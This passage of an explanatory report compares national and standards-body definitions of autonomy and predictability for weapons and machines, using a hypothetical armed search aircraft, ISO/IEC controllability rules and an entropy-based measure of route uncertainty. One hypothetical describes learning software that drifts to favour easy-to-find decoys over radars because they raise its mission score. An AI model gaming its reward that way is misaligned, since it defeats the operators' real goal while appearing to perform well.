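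The French definition doesn't use the word "unpredictable", but its clause on changing rules addresses that concern, since a weapon that rewrites its rules for choosing targets can go beyond anything its commander agreed to. France therefore reserves full autonomy for systems that can change what NATO calls their "defined parameters". A system that stays within its parameters is autonomous under NATO's definition but at most partially autonomous under the French one. A system that can change its own parameters is fully autonomous under the French definition, but arguably not autonomous at all under NATO's, because it no longer acts within defined parameters.

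China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons in a 2018 paper for the same talks. The weapon is lethal. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task. Nobody can terminate it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. It also evolves by learning from its environment and expanding its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations". Of all the national texts, this one gives unpredictability the largest role, and it treats unpredictability as a defect. The weapon's functions may change in ways people don't expect, whereas NATO's definition describes a system whose route may be unpredictable.

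If a weapon must have all five characteristics, almost nothing could qualify. No army has an obvious use for a weapon that it cannot stop and that attacks indiscriminately, since such a weapon would presumably attack the army's own troops too. In the same year, Chinese delegates said they would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

A second Chinese paper, in 2022, used the list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added an "acceptable" group. Acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy, but people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the basic legal rules on whom and what an attack may hit. Many weapons, such as a radar-hunting drone without a data link, fit neither group. The drone is not acceptable because nobody can suspend it after launch, but it attacks only radars and learns nothing, so it lacks two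 of the features that define unacceptable weapons. Drones of roughly this type are already on the market, including the Harpy, which China has bought.

### Germany, the Netherlands and the table

Germany has described lethal autonomous weapons as those that completely exclude people from decisions about their use. In 2018 its delegation called the ability to learn and develop self-awareness indispensable to autonomy, the most demanding condition any of these governments has proposed.

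The Dutch approach is closer to the American one. The Cipher Brief reported that, at the UN talks, the Netherlands proposed defining an autonomous weapon as "a weapon that, without human intervention", selects and engages targets. The full text adds that the targets match criteria people set in advance, that a human has decided to deploy the weapon, and that nobody can stop the attack once it is under way. This definition of autonomy includes some predictability, since whoever launches the weapon knows what kind of thing it will attack.

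The table applies each definition to the armed search aircraft, with its route-planning software, its box and its abort button.

| State and date | What the definition turns on | Role of predictability | Is the armed search aircraft autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Selecting and engaging targets without further intervention | None in the definition; a duty elsewhere in the directive | Yes, and operator-supervised if the abort button works in time |
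| Britain, 2017 | Understanding higher-level intent | Overall activity predictable, individual actions perhaps not | No |
| Britain, 2022 (NATO wording) | Deciding and acting toward goals within defined parameters | Course of action may be unpredictable | Yes |
| Canada | Composing and selecting courses of action | None | Yes |
| France, 2021 | Changing its own rules beyond the set framework | Implied: the command can no longer foresee the rules | Partially |
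| China, 2018 and 2022 | Five characteristics, including no way to stop it | Learning that exceeds human expectations | Not in the 2018 sense; probably "acceptable" in 2022 |
| Germany | Excluding people from decisions about its use | None stated | No |
| Netherlands | Selecting targets by preset criteria, with no way to stop the attack | Type of target known in advance | No, but yes without the abort button |

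A shared text may eventually replace some of these national definitions. In 2026 the UN expert group agreed on how to characterise lethal autonomous weapons but, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, has not yet defined them.

### Renouncing weapons that nobody has

The British definition drew the sharpest criticism. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, criticised it in papers written for the UN talks and in later work on British policy. It argued that if "autonomous" means able to understand a commander's intent, no autonomous weapon exists, and a government gives up nothing by promising never to build one. The promise would not restrict any weapon below that threshold, including those that find and attack targets without anyone's approval. In its view, rules were needed for the simpler weapons that engineers could already build, and Britain's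 definition excluded these from the discussion.

A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence reached a similar conclusion in 2018. It found that the British definition differed from those of most other governments and thought that this weakened Britain's influence in the international debate. It asked the government to bring the definition into line with the rest of the world's within eight months. The government answered that the Ministry of Defence had no plans to change it.

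The ministry's strict definition gives its staff a fixed meaning against which to check manufacturers' looser claims, and a lower threshold has drawbacks too. Horowitz and Kahn point out that the Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in guns, both in service since the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. A ban on every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself would include these defences, which crews rely on to stay alive, and few governments would sign it. The United States can use a low threshold because crossing it triggers a review. Britain promised not to have weapons it defines as autonomous, which pushed its threshold up. Each definition has to be judged together with its consequence, and Britain's combination changes least because the high threshold makes the promise empty.

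The same objection applies to France's 2016 paper and even more strongly to China's 2018 list. France partly answered it in 2021 by distinguishing fully autonomous weapons from partially autonomous ones, because its conditions on the latter apply to machines that armies can buy.

The ministry gave a different defence to a second Lords committee in 2023. It had by then adopted NATO's definition of "autonomous", but it told the committee that it had no operative definition of an autonomous *weapon*. It argued that such terms had acquired meanings beyond their literal sense, and that a narrow definition could soon become outdated and hinder international talks. In its report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee said it was surprised and thought a durable definition was possible. It proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets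 with lethal force without further interaction by an operator. A partially autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of autonomy in those functions.

The ministry again declined to adopt a definition in February 2024. It replied that existing law already prohibited the conduct that worried the committee. It also objected that people often want a definition as the first step toward a treaty banning certain systems, and it considered such a treaty a threat to British defence interests during the war in Ukraine. The ministry was franker here than in its earlier answers, and it partly conceded the critics' point by accepting that the choice of words affects what a state may have to give up.

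Instead of defining autonomy, British policy since 2022 has rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording avoids the old criticism because it applies to simple and sophisticated weapons alike, so it no longer matters whether the armed search aircraft understands its orders. However, it is hard to tell what counts as "context-appropriate". The US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has the same problem, and Just Security notes that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the circumstances. Britain would still have to say whether one operator with an abort button is enough involvement, since the policy's wording alone does not settle this.

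## How do civil standards bodies define autonomy?

Civil standards bodies' definitions of autonomy differ from one another as much as those of the armed forces do. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published one definition that a robot vacuum cleaner meets and another, published jointly with a partner organisation, that hardly any existing machine meets. Neither definition mentions unpredictability, nor do the main definitions for unmanned vehicles, cars and civil drones.

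### Two ISO vocabularies

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO 8373, 2021) defines autonomy as the ability "to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The robot vacuum qualifies because it senses a table leg, turns and carries on cleaning. The search aircraft also qualifies because it uses its position, fuel level and the signals it receives to carry out its task.

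In this vocabulary, a robot needs only "a degree of autonomy", which an assessor can judge by the quality of the robot's decision-making and its independence from people. A mechanical arm that a person operates by remote control is a "robotic device" rather than a robot.

ISO's draft revision of *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) keeps the definition of autonomy unchanged and describes several operating modes. In automatic mode a robot executes programmed tasks, while in autonomous mode it accomplishes its assigned mission without direct human intervention. The draft's example of autonomous mode is a service robot waiting for a command, which is highly predictable behavior. In semi-autonomous mode, a person and the program control the robot together, and either may override the other. For instance, the program may overrule the person to avoid a collision, a case that the phrases "in the loop"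 and "on the loop" do not cover.

*Information technology* (2022), the artificial intelligence vocabulary that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote as ISO/IEC 22989, sets a far higher threshold. A system counts as autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain without outside intervention, control or oversight. The search aircraft would qualify only if it could switch from radars to another target, or move to a different region, without anyone directing or supervising the change.

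In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". ISO/IEC define an AI agent as an *automated* entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which is close to NATO's description of an *autonomous* system. Translating NATO's "autonomous" into ISO/IEC terms would therefore sometimes require "automated", the word NATO contrasts it with.

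The nearest military equivalent to "autonomous" AI as ISO/IEC 22989 defines it is the French ethics committee's "fully autonomous" weapon. Such a high threshold does no harm in a standard vocabulary, which commits no one to a policy. But a government that pledged to avoid "autonomous" AI, as the standard defines it, would invite the same criticism as Britain did with its pledge on weapons.

### Unpredictability as a reason for control

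The AI vocabulary covers autonomy and predictability in separate clauses, and groups predictability with reliability, controllability and other aspects of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC's later *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) addresses what designers should do about unpredictable behaviour. Its introduction says that controllability matters because some characteristics of AI systems make their behaviour harder to predict, which can put people at risk.

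Controllability is the property that lets a controller intervene in a system's functioning. This requires the system to be able to show the controller its state and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller may be a person or another machine, so a separate device that turns the search aircraft back at the edge of its box could count as a controller.

ISO/IEC accept that designers cannot list every state of some systems in advance. In deep learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples, and nobody can fully determine the range of outputs beforehand, so unidentified states may always exist. The specification also separates safety from correct operation. If an enemy jams the radio link, the search aircraft may keep searching as its designers intended, but it has entered an "out of control state", which counts as unsafe because the aircraft can no longer receive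 instructions.

NATO's entry combines autonomy and potential unpredictability in one definition. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an engineer can ask how predictable and controllable any automated system is, whether or not anyone calls it autonomous. This seems better for engineering, because the aircraft that follows waypoints back and forth between two radars also needs someone who can recall it.

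### Missions and decisions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a framework for unmanned systems in 2003, at first to support a US Army programme that planned to use many robots. Its *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004) defines a system as operating autonomously when it receives its mission from a human and accomplishes it "with or without further human-robot interaction". Version 2.0 (2008) also allows the mission to come from another system. Under this wording, the search aircraft could receive its mission from a second aircraft and still be operating autonomously.

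Under NIST's stricter definition, which Besser and Göge restate, a "fully autonomous" system can accomplish its assigned mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention, while adapting to operational and environmental conditions. Of the civil definitions, this one most resembles NATO's. It includes a goal set from outside, limits, and a response to changing circumstances, but it does not require the course of action to be optimal or mention that it may be unpredictable.

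The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, from a British research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, come closer to the subject of unpredictability. They describe autonomy as "the capability to make decisions free from human control". The programme acknowledges that all software makes decisions in the sense of taking one branch of the code rather than another, but the definition refers to decisions that a person might otherwise have made, such as stopping at a red light. The programme would call a kettle that switches itself off automatic rather than autonomous. It expects people to use "autonomy" where the environment is open, the range of options is very large, and assessing the situation or choosing what to do involves considerable uncertainty.

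That uncertainty concerns the task, whereas NATO's unpredictability concerns what an observer can foresee. A task can be uncertain even when the system's behavior is predictable. For example, the search aircraft's sensors may not show whether a faint signal comes from a radar or a decoy, but the planner knows that the aircraft will fly toward the signal either way.

### Levels of autonomy

Many bodies grade autonomy on a scale. NIST's 2004 framework rates a system's autonomy with a number up to 10, based on three factors: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the amount of human interaction. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007) sets out measures for each factor.

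A system can rate high on one of the three factors and low on another. When Besser and Göge applied the model, they placed a slow, long-endurance drone toward the lower end for autonomy, because its mission is complex and enemy air defences can reach it. They expected more autonomy from a future hypersonic strike vehicle because its mission is simpler and resembles that of a cruise missile, yet they had classed cruise missiles as automation. If the factors are combined into a single number, a machine that does a simple job alone could score the same as one that does a hard job with help.

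The best-known scale is for cars and comes from SAE International, an engineering body for the vehicle and aerospace industries. SAE's *J3016* (2021), which ISO also publishes as ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has six levels, from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full driving automation. The levels differ mainly in how they divide the work between the person and the system. At Levels 1 and 2 the system does only part of the driving. At Level 3 it does all of the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 it can also bring the car to a safe stop by itself when something goes wrong. Level 5 removes the restriction to certain conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather, which SAE calls the "operational design domain".

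A higher level does not mean a more sophisticated or less predictable machine. SAE International points out that Level 4 airport shuttles have run for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs much more capable technology and is presumably much harder for an observer to predict.

*J3016* avoids the word "autonomous". Robotics researchers once used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but people gradually came to use it to mean "automated". The looser usage obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. SAE calls a car "cooperative" rather than autonomous if it needs data from other vehicles or a control centre for important functions. *J3016* also objects to the word because autonomy means self-government in law, and even the most advanced driving system follows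 algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

SAE has not applied this advice to all its work. *SAE ARP6128*, a terminology for unmanned systems, builds on the NIST framework and focuses on autonomy and ways of measuring performance. New scales also continue to appear. ISO (2025), for example, published levels of automation and autonomy for earth-moving machinery.

In *Coming to Terms*, an article for the vertical-flight industry, Newman (2020) rejects such scales as unsound. He argues that "autonomous" is a yes-or-no property because a person or system performs a task either autonomously or under supervision. This definition works reasonably well for one narrow task, and it fits Scharre's advice to name the function. But a flight consists of many tasks, and a yes-or-no label doesn't show how much control a supervisor has.

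### When the pilot cannot intervene

Aviation regulators apply the term "autonomous" to operations rather than machines. The EU's drone rules (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025) define an autonomous operation as one in which an unmanned aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". British law uses the same wording. The aircraft's software does not affect the classification. If the planner took the radio out of the waypoint aircraft, its flight would be an autonomous operation even though it would be completely predictable. The search aircraft's flight would not be one as long as a pilot could take over, even though the aircraft composes its own route.

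*GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), states that carrying out a pre-programmed emergency procedure, such as an automatic return to home, "does not constitute an autonomous operation". Without this exclusion, the definition, read literally, would also cover any drone that loses its radio link and flies home by itself. The guidance uses "automatic" and "automated" only for flights that follow pre-programmed instructions while the pilot can still intervene.

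The exception is sensible because, without it, a safety feature found on many small drones would make ordinary flights count as autonomous. But it also makes the definition depend partly on the aircraft's software, which the definition otherwise ignores. If the search aircraft loses its link at minute thirty and flies home as programmed, the operation is not autonomous. If it instead keeps choosing its own route around the box, the operation becomes autonomous mid-flight, although only the radio signal has changed.

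### Four systems under five definitions

The table compares two civil definitions with three military ones across four systems. The first system is a ship's close-in gun, which uses radar to track incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it fires at any track that meets preset criteria unless the crew stop it. The other three are unarmed aircraft: the waypoint aircraft, the search aircraft with fixed software, and the same search aircraft with software that adjusts itself after each mission.

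| Definition | Close-in gun in automatic mode | Waypoint aircraft | Search aircraft, fixed software | Search aircraft, in-service learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Automated: preset rules turn a radar track into gunfire | Automated: the plan fixes its route and responses | Autonomous: it works out its own route inside the box | Autonomous, provided that learning leaves its limits alone |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapon, operator-supervised if the crew can stop it in time | Not covered: unarmed | Not covered unless armed | Not covered unless armed |
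| Britain, 2017 | Automated: anyone who knows the rules can predict its response | Automated, for the same reason | Neither: it does not understand intent, but the rules alone do not reveal its route | Neither: learning to search better is not understanding intent |
| ISO 8373 | Autonomous: it does its task from sensor data without a person | Autonomous to a low degree: it uses position and fuel data to follow its plan | Autonomous to a higher degree | Autonomous to a higher degree |
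| ISO/IEC 22989 | Automated: it cannot change its goal or domain of use | Automated, for the same reason | Automated, for the same reason | Automated, unless learning can change its goal or domain of use |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Someone could call the gun autonomous under NATO's entry because it "decides" which of two missiles to fire at first, and fixed route-planning software arguably also fits NATO's entry for "automated". The contrast between the two ISO vocabularies is less debatable. All four systems are autonomous to some degree under ISO 8373, and all four are automated under ISO/IEC 22989, with one possible exception.

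That exception is hard to judge. Suppose the learning aircraft's software scores each mission by the number of transmitters it logs, and over ten missions it adjusts itself to favour decoys, which are easier to find than radars. Nobody has changed the score that the software maximises, but the aircraft now in effect searches for decoys. ISO/IEC's definition does not settle whether the aircraft's goal has changed.

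Otherwise, in-service learning does not affect the classification, though it matters a great deal to testers, because after ten missions the aircraft may no longer fly as it did when it passed its tests. ISO/IEC use a separate term, "continuous learning", for training that continues during operation, and the controllability specification has separate requirements for systems that learn this way.

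### Buying an "autonomous" system

A manufacturer could truthfully sell the close-in gun as autonomous by citing ISO 8373. A British officer would have been correct to call it automated under the 2017 doctrine, and a Pentagon official would be correct to call it an autonomous weapon system and apply the directive to it.

A contract that uses the word "autonomous" without citing a definition can cause problems. If a ministry invites bids for "an autonomous search aircraft", a supplier could offer the waypoint aircraft and meet the ISO 8373 definition. Under ISO/IEC 22989, the supplier would have to offer an aircraft that can give itself a different mission, which the ministry presumably doesn't want. A clause that forbids "autonomous functions" would exclude even the waypoint aircraft under ISO 8373, but under ISO/IEC 22989 it could allow an aircraft that changes its own behaviour after every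 flight.

Citing a standard by number and edition fixes the meaning of a term, but it may not give the buyer anything to test. SAE International acknowledges that no set of tests can conclusively establish a driving system's level, because the level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do. A Level 3 car therefore remains Level 3 even when the person who should be ready to take over has fallen asleep.

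Military buyers could, however, borrow a practice from *J3016*, which requires anyone describing a driving feature at Levels 1 to 4 to state both its level and the conditions in which it works. A contract for the search aircraft could likewise require it to plan its own route within an area of up to 40 km by 40 km, in winds of up to 30 km/h, and to turn for home within ten seconds of an operator's command. Inspectors could test each requirement without agreeing on whether the aircraft is autonomous.

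## What can it mean for a machine to be predictable?

A contract could also require the search aircraft to be "predictable", but inspectors could not test that requirement without knowing who must predict what, how far ahead and how precisely. The same flight can be almost perfectly predictable or almost entirely unpredictable, depending on these details.

The American Meteorological Society's glossary defines predictability as the extent to which someone can predict a system's future states from knowledge of its present and past states. People differ in how much of that knowledge they have. An engineer with a copy of the search software and a live feed of every sensor reading could compute the aircraft's next turn as it happens, while the operator, who has only a map display, has to guess.

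Official texts also apply "unpredictable" to different things. France's 2016 paper for the UN talks, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, called lethal autonomous weapons unpredictable because they could select targets independently of the criteria people had programmed. NATO's entry applies the word to a course of action, which for the search aircraft is little more than its route. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by contrast, is mainly about whether people can anticipate how well and how safely AI systems will perform, and argues that such predictability should take priority over performance.

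The aircraft's position is harder to predict further ahead. It can fly at most 2.7 km in a minute, so anyone watching the display can say roughly where it will be one minute from now, but in fifteen minutes it can cross the whole box. It is also easier to predict which half of the box the aircraft will be in than which square kilometre. Weather forecasters have the same two problems. The US National Academies' *Predictability Science*, from a workshop on forecasting water, describes how methods of predicting rainfall perform differently at different lead times and levels of aggregation.

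### Actions, outcomes, effects and failure rates

On any mission, people may want to predict the aircraft's actions, such as its turns, or the outcome, such as whether it stays in the box and reports by the deadline. They may also want to predict the effects on people and objects, such as damage to a clinic beside the radar if the aircraft carries a warhead. Over many flights, they may want to predict a failure rate. A maintenance officer with good records may expect one engine failure in every thousand flights without knowing which flight it will be.

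The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), uses a simpler division. Predictability in the narrow sense means knowing how a system carries out its task, and in the broad sense it means knowing what will result. An anti-personnel mine is highly predictable in the narrow sense, because it explodes when anything above a certain weight presses on it, but highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. The ICRC makes the same point about weapons that loiter over an area and attack radars. The user knows what kind of signal will trigger an attack, but not which radar the weapon will hit, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby.

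This division is useful for weapons law, but it doesn't separate the process from the actions. The search aircraft's planner can know every rule in the software without being able to predict the route. The broad sense also combines outcomes with effects. If only one radar is transmitting in the box, the user of a loitering weapon may be nearly certain which radar it will destroy but have no idea who is standing next to that radar.

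### Reliability, explainability and determinism

Engineers have long judged weapons by their reliability, as the ethicist Wendell Wallach told the UN weapons talks in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016). He argued that defining predictability would help to show whether autonomous weapons are more hazardous than existing ones. The ICRC treats reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A loitering weapon that never malfunctions is reliable, but its effects may still be unpredictable. An old drone whose engine cuts out whenever it climbs above 3,000 m is unreliable, but anyone who knows about the fault can predict the failure.

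Claims about reliability need the same kind of detail as claims about predictability. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* recommends asking whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular user operates it. The search aircraft might be reliable at finding large air-defence radars with an experienced crew, but much less reliable at finding small ones with a newly trained crew.

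A system is explainable if people can understand why it did something. After a flight, an engineer may be able to explain every turn the aircraft made by pointing to the signal that caused it, although nobody could have predicted the turns before take-off. Conversely, operators who have watched a hundred flights may learn that the aircraft nearly always investigates signals near roads, even if nobody can explain why its neural network ranks those signals so highly.

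A system is deterministic if the same inputs and starting state always produce the same behaviour. The search software can be deterministic and still surprise its planner, as the replay of a recorded flight showed. The ICRC adds that more complex software and sensors make even rule-based systems less predictable. Randomness does not always make the outcome uncertain. An aircraft that chooses the order of its eight search legs at random is not deterministic, but with enough fuel and time it will cover the whole box on every flight.

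### Technical and operational predictability

By 2020, diplomats had been discussing predictable weapons for years without agreeing on what "predictable" meant. *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, described "significant ambiguity" about the term and announced a study of it. That study, Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), distinguished technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs its task as well in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions on a mission.

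If the search aircraft finds radars as often in service as it did in trials, it is technically predictable, even though its operator can't say where it will turn next. Some operational unpredictability is unavoidable, because armies send such aircraft into situations nobody can fully describe in advance. Technical predictability doesn't guarantee quality. An aircraft that found one radar in ten during trials and still finds one in ten in service is technically predictable.

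*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later UNIDIR summary, adds that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable. It depends partly on the environment and on how well the people involved can understand the system. A new crew could therefore make the search aircraft less predictable even if the software stayed the same. This seems to conflict with the 2020 study's proposal to develop standard metrics for grading predictability, as listed in *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*. The two are compatible if each grade specifies the crew and the conditions to which it applies.

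### The predictability problem

In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability as the degree to which someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their "predictability problem" covers any outcome, correct or incorrect, that people could not have foreseen when they deployed the system, even if it follows logically from the way the system works.

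Taddeo and colleagues argue that developers can't account for every source of error, and that even a system without errors may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted. The search aircraft that logs decoys is a good example of the second point, since its software has no bug.

Their definition depends on what people can foresee at deployment, so an operator who works out thirty minutes in that the aircraft is chasing decoys may be able to call it back but has not made it more predictable. This makes sense for a weapon that nobody can recall, but it undervalues supervision. Taddeo and colleagues partly make up for this by recommending that rules cover teams of people and machines, rather than AI systems alone. They also suggest adapting the safety-management principle that risks must be as low as reasonably practical, and accepting less risk where a system supports higher-impact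 decisions.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe unpredictability as a spectrum and point out that hardware and software limit what any machine can do. The search aircraft can't exceed its top speed or fire a missile it doesn't carry. They also think that a highly unpredictable system may be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible. That might include an unarmed aircraft wandering over empty sea, but it would not include one carrying a warhead over a town.

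### Expected motion and revealing motion

Roboticists distinguish predictability from legibility, which people often confuse. A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly.

Suppose the aircraft is heading for one of two valleys, both 20 km ahead, one 5 km to the left and the other 5 km to the right. A planner who knows it is going to the left valley expects it to turn about 14 degrees left and fly straight there. A helicopter pilot in the same airspace doesn't know which valley it is heading for. After 2 km on the direct route, the aircraft is only about half a kilometre left of its old course, so the pilot may still be unsure. If it had turned 45 degrees left instead, it would be 1.4 km to the left and its destination would be much clearer. The wide turn is more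 legible to the pilot but less predictable to the planner. It also makes the destination clearer to the enemy, which is a good reason to tell the pilot by radio instead.

Measuring predictability in this sense requires knowing what observers expect. Many mathematical models assume that the observer and the robot score possible movements by the same formula. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) calls this assumption convenient but restrictive, since people's expectations rarely come as an explicit formula. It proposes collecting examples of motions people would choose or endorse for a task, fitting a statistical model to them, and refining the model with the corrections people make while the robot moves. For the search aircraft, a researcher could ask twenty operators to draw the route they expect and compare the drawings with the route flown. The result would apply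 to those operators but might not apply to a different air force.

### How well people foresee what AI systems do

Several recent experiments have tested people's predictions directly, mostly with simple agents that move around a grid. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught participants how two robots behave. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package on a four-by-three grid. It earned rewards for the delivery and for passing recharge stations, and was penalised for driving through mud. The other could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each move. Narayan replaced mud and recharge stations with coloured shapes so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants then predicted the robots' moves on maps they hadn't seen.

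Participants were helped to remember the robots' rules for longer by correcting examples of wrong robot behaviour and putting their reasoning into words. Those who predicted best worked backwards from the robot's moves to the rewards behind them. But Narayan notes that in earlier studies people's understanding of subtle behaviour seemed to stop improving, even after several kinds of teaching. The conditions favoured prediction, because the robots followed fixed rewards and always took the best route.

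Explanations can make an agent much easier to predict. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw part of an agent's track, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 to 18 times as high with the new method's explanations as with no explanation or either of two other kinds. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would then be right 80% to 95% of the time. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between these explanations and ones written by human experts.

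People seem to predict the behavior of a team of agents better when an explanation shows what is uncertain. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared explanations that covered only individual agents with ones that showed how the agents' tasks depended on each other and which features were certain or uncertain. People given the second kind predicted more accurately whether tasks would happen and which ones.

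The time horizons in this research are short. In one experiment in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people saw three example tracks from an agent and 20 steps of a new track, then predicted the agent's next five actions. The researchers stopped at five partly to avoid tiring the participants. An operator who wants to know where the search aircraft will be in an hour has a much harder task.

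The clearest evidence of a systematic mistake comes from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025). Participants first made economic choices, such as how much risk to take or how to share money. They then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to the model's average choice. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individual participants also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted better. Participants were substantially better at predicting other people's choices than the model's.

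He and colleagues describe these errors with a simple model, which can be written as:

predicted choice = average human choice + *r* × (AI's choice − average human choice) + *ρ* × (own choice − average human choice)

Someone who understood the AI perfectly would have *r* = 1 and *ρ* = 0. As a hypothetical example, suppose people give away $20 of $100 on average, the AI gives away $50, and one participant would give away $40. With *r* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, the participant predicts that the AI will give away 20 + 0.2 × (50 − 20) + 0.5 × (40 − 20) = $36, which is $14 too low.

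He and his colleagues accept that newer models may make choices closer to what people expect, which would reduce the first error. They think the second is likely to last, because people with different preferences will still make different predictions about the same machine. Dividing money is very different from searching for radars, but an operator who used to fly search missions might make the same mistake and expect the aircraft to turn where a human pilot would.

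### Eight routes, one outcome

These experiments mostly count correct predictions, which is a reasonable start, but a full measure should also include how much uncertainty is left. Suppose that in trials the search aircraft chose each of eight routes equally often, and nothing the operator could see beforehand indicated which one it would take. The operator's best guess would then be right one time in eight.

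The remaining uncertainty can be measured in bits, using a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each route, and the sum runs over all routes. With eight equally likely routes, H = log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the operator would need the answers to three yes-or-no questions to identify the route, each ruling out half of those remaining.

The uncertainty can differ even when the best guess is right equally often. If the aircraft flew two routes equally often, the best guess would be right 50% of the time and the uncertainty would be 1 bit. If it flew a favourite route half the time and otherwise chose equally among the other seven, the best guess would still be right 50% of the time, but the uncertainty would be 2.4 bits. An operator who guessed wrong would know which route the aircraft had taken in the first case but would have seven routes to check in the second.

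The numbers also depend on the observer and the level of detail. Once the observer sees the aircraft make a turn that rules out four routes, the uncertainty falls to 2 bits. If four routes go north and four go south, and the operator only needs to know the direction, the uncertainty is 1 bit from the start. Confidence doesn't change these numbers, so an operator who feels sure that the aircraft will take the valley route will still be right only 12.5% of the time.

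Now suppose that the aircraft also stayed in the box and reported on time in 999 of 1,000 trials. If the trials are a good guide, a prediction that it will do both on the next flight has a 99.9% chance of being right, and the uncertainty is about 0.01 bits. The aircraft's actions are hard to predict, but this outcome is nearly certain. Britain's 2017 doctrine described this situation when it said that overall activity would be predictable but individual actions might not be.

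A machine's measured predictability depends on which outcome is chosen. If the aircraft found the radar in only 600 of those trials, a prediction that it will find the radar next time has a 60% chance of being right, and the uncertainty is 0.97 bits, close to that of a coin toss. By choosing a different outcome, a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99.9% predictability for an aircraft that fails to find the radar in 40% of trials.

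### Different terrain and a different enemy

In this example, all these figures come from trials over flat farmland with one real radar and no decoys. The ICRC warns that a system that is predictable in one environment may become unpredictable in another. The table gives invented but plausible figures for two changes in these conditions.

| Conditions | Operator's best guess at the route | Uncertainty about the route | In the box and reporting on time |
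|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, as in the trials | 12.5% | 3 bits | 999 in 1,000 |
| Mountains that leave two safe routes and block some radio links | 50% | 1 bit | 800 in 1,000 |
| Farmland with a decoy the operator doesn't know about | 12.5% | 3 bits | 999 in 1,000 |

In the mountains, the aircraft's actions become easier to predict, but uncertainty about the outcome rises from about 0.01 to 0.72 bits. A test that measured only how well operators could predict the route would show an improvement.

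Suppose the enemy has watched enough flights to know that the aircraft turns toward faint signals, and places a decoy that draws it onto one particular route. The enemy can now predict the route 90% of the time, while the operator is still guessing among eight. The operator's row of figures does not change. The aircraft still stays in the box and reports on time, but it reports the position of the decoy, which may ruin the mission.

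An enemy also affects how to combine the figures. If a tenth of missions took place in mountains, the aircraft would stay in the box and report on time in about 979 of every 1,000 flights overall. That average would be useful for planning if chance decided where the missions took place. But an enemy who knows about the radio problem will put radars in the mountains, and then the relevant figure is the one for mountain flights, 800 in every 1,000. The ICRC points out that forces using autonomous weapons can assume their adversaries will constantly try to fool them.

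To reduce unpredictability, the ICRC suggests measures such as limiting the environment, area and time in which a system operates. A commander could restrict the search aircraft to farmland like that in the trials, where the figure of 999 in 1,000 should hold. The mountains would then go unsearched, and the enemy could still put decoys on the farmland.

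## Why can the best course of action be hard to predict?

NATO's phrase "optimal but potentially unpredictable" is consistent because a planner can know what counts as the best route without being able to work out which route that is. Predicting it would take all the aircraft's data, unlimited time and an enemy who never reacted. Real planners have none of these, and their software may also have learned its behaviour through training, which leaves no set of rules that anyone can read. Better equipment or planning can overcome only some of these obstacles.

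### More routes than anyone can check

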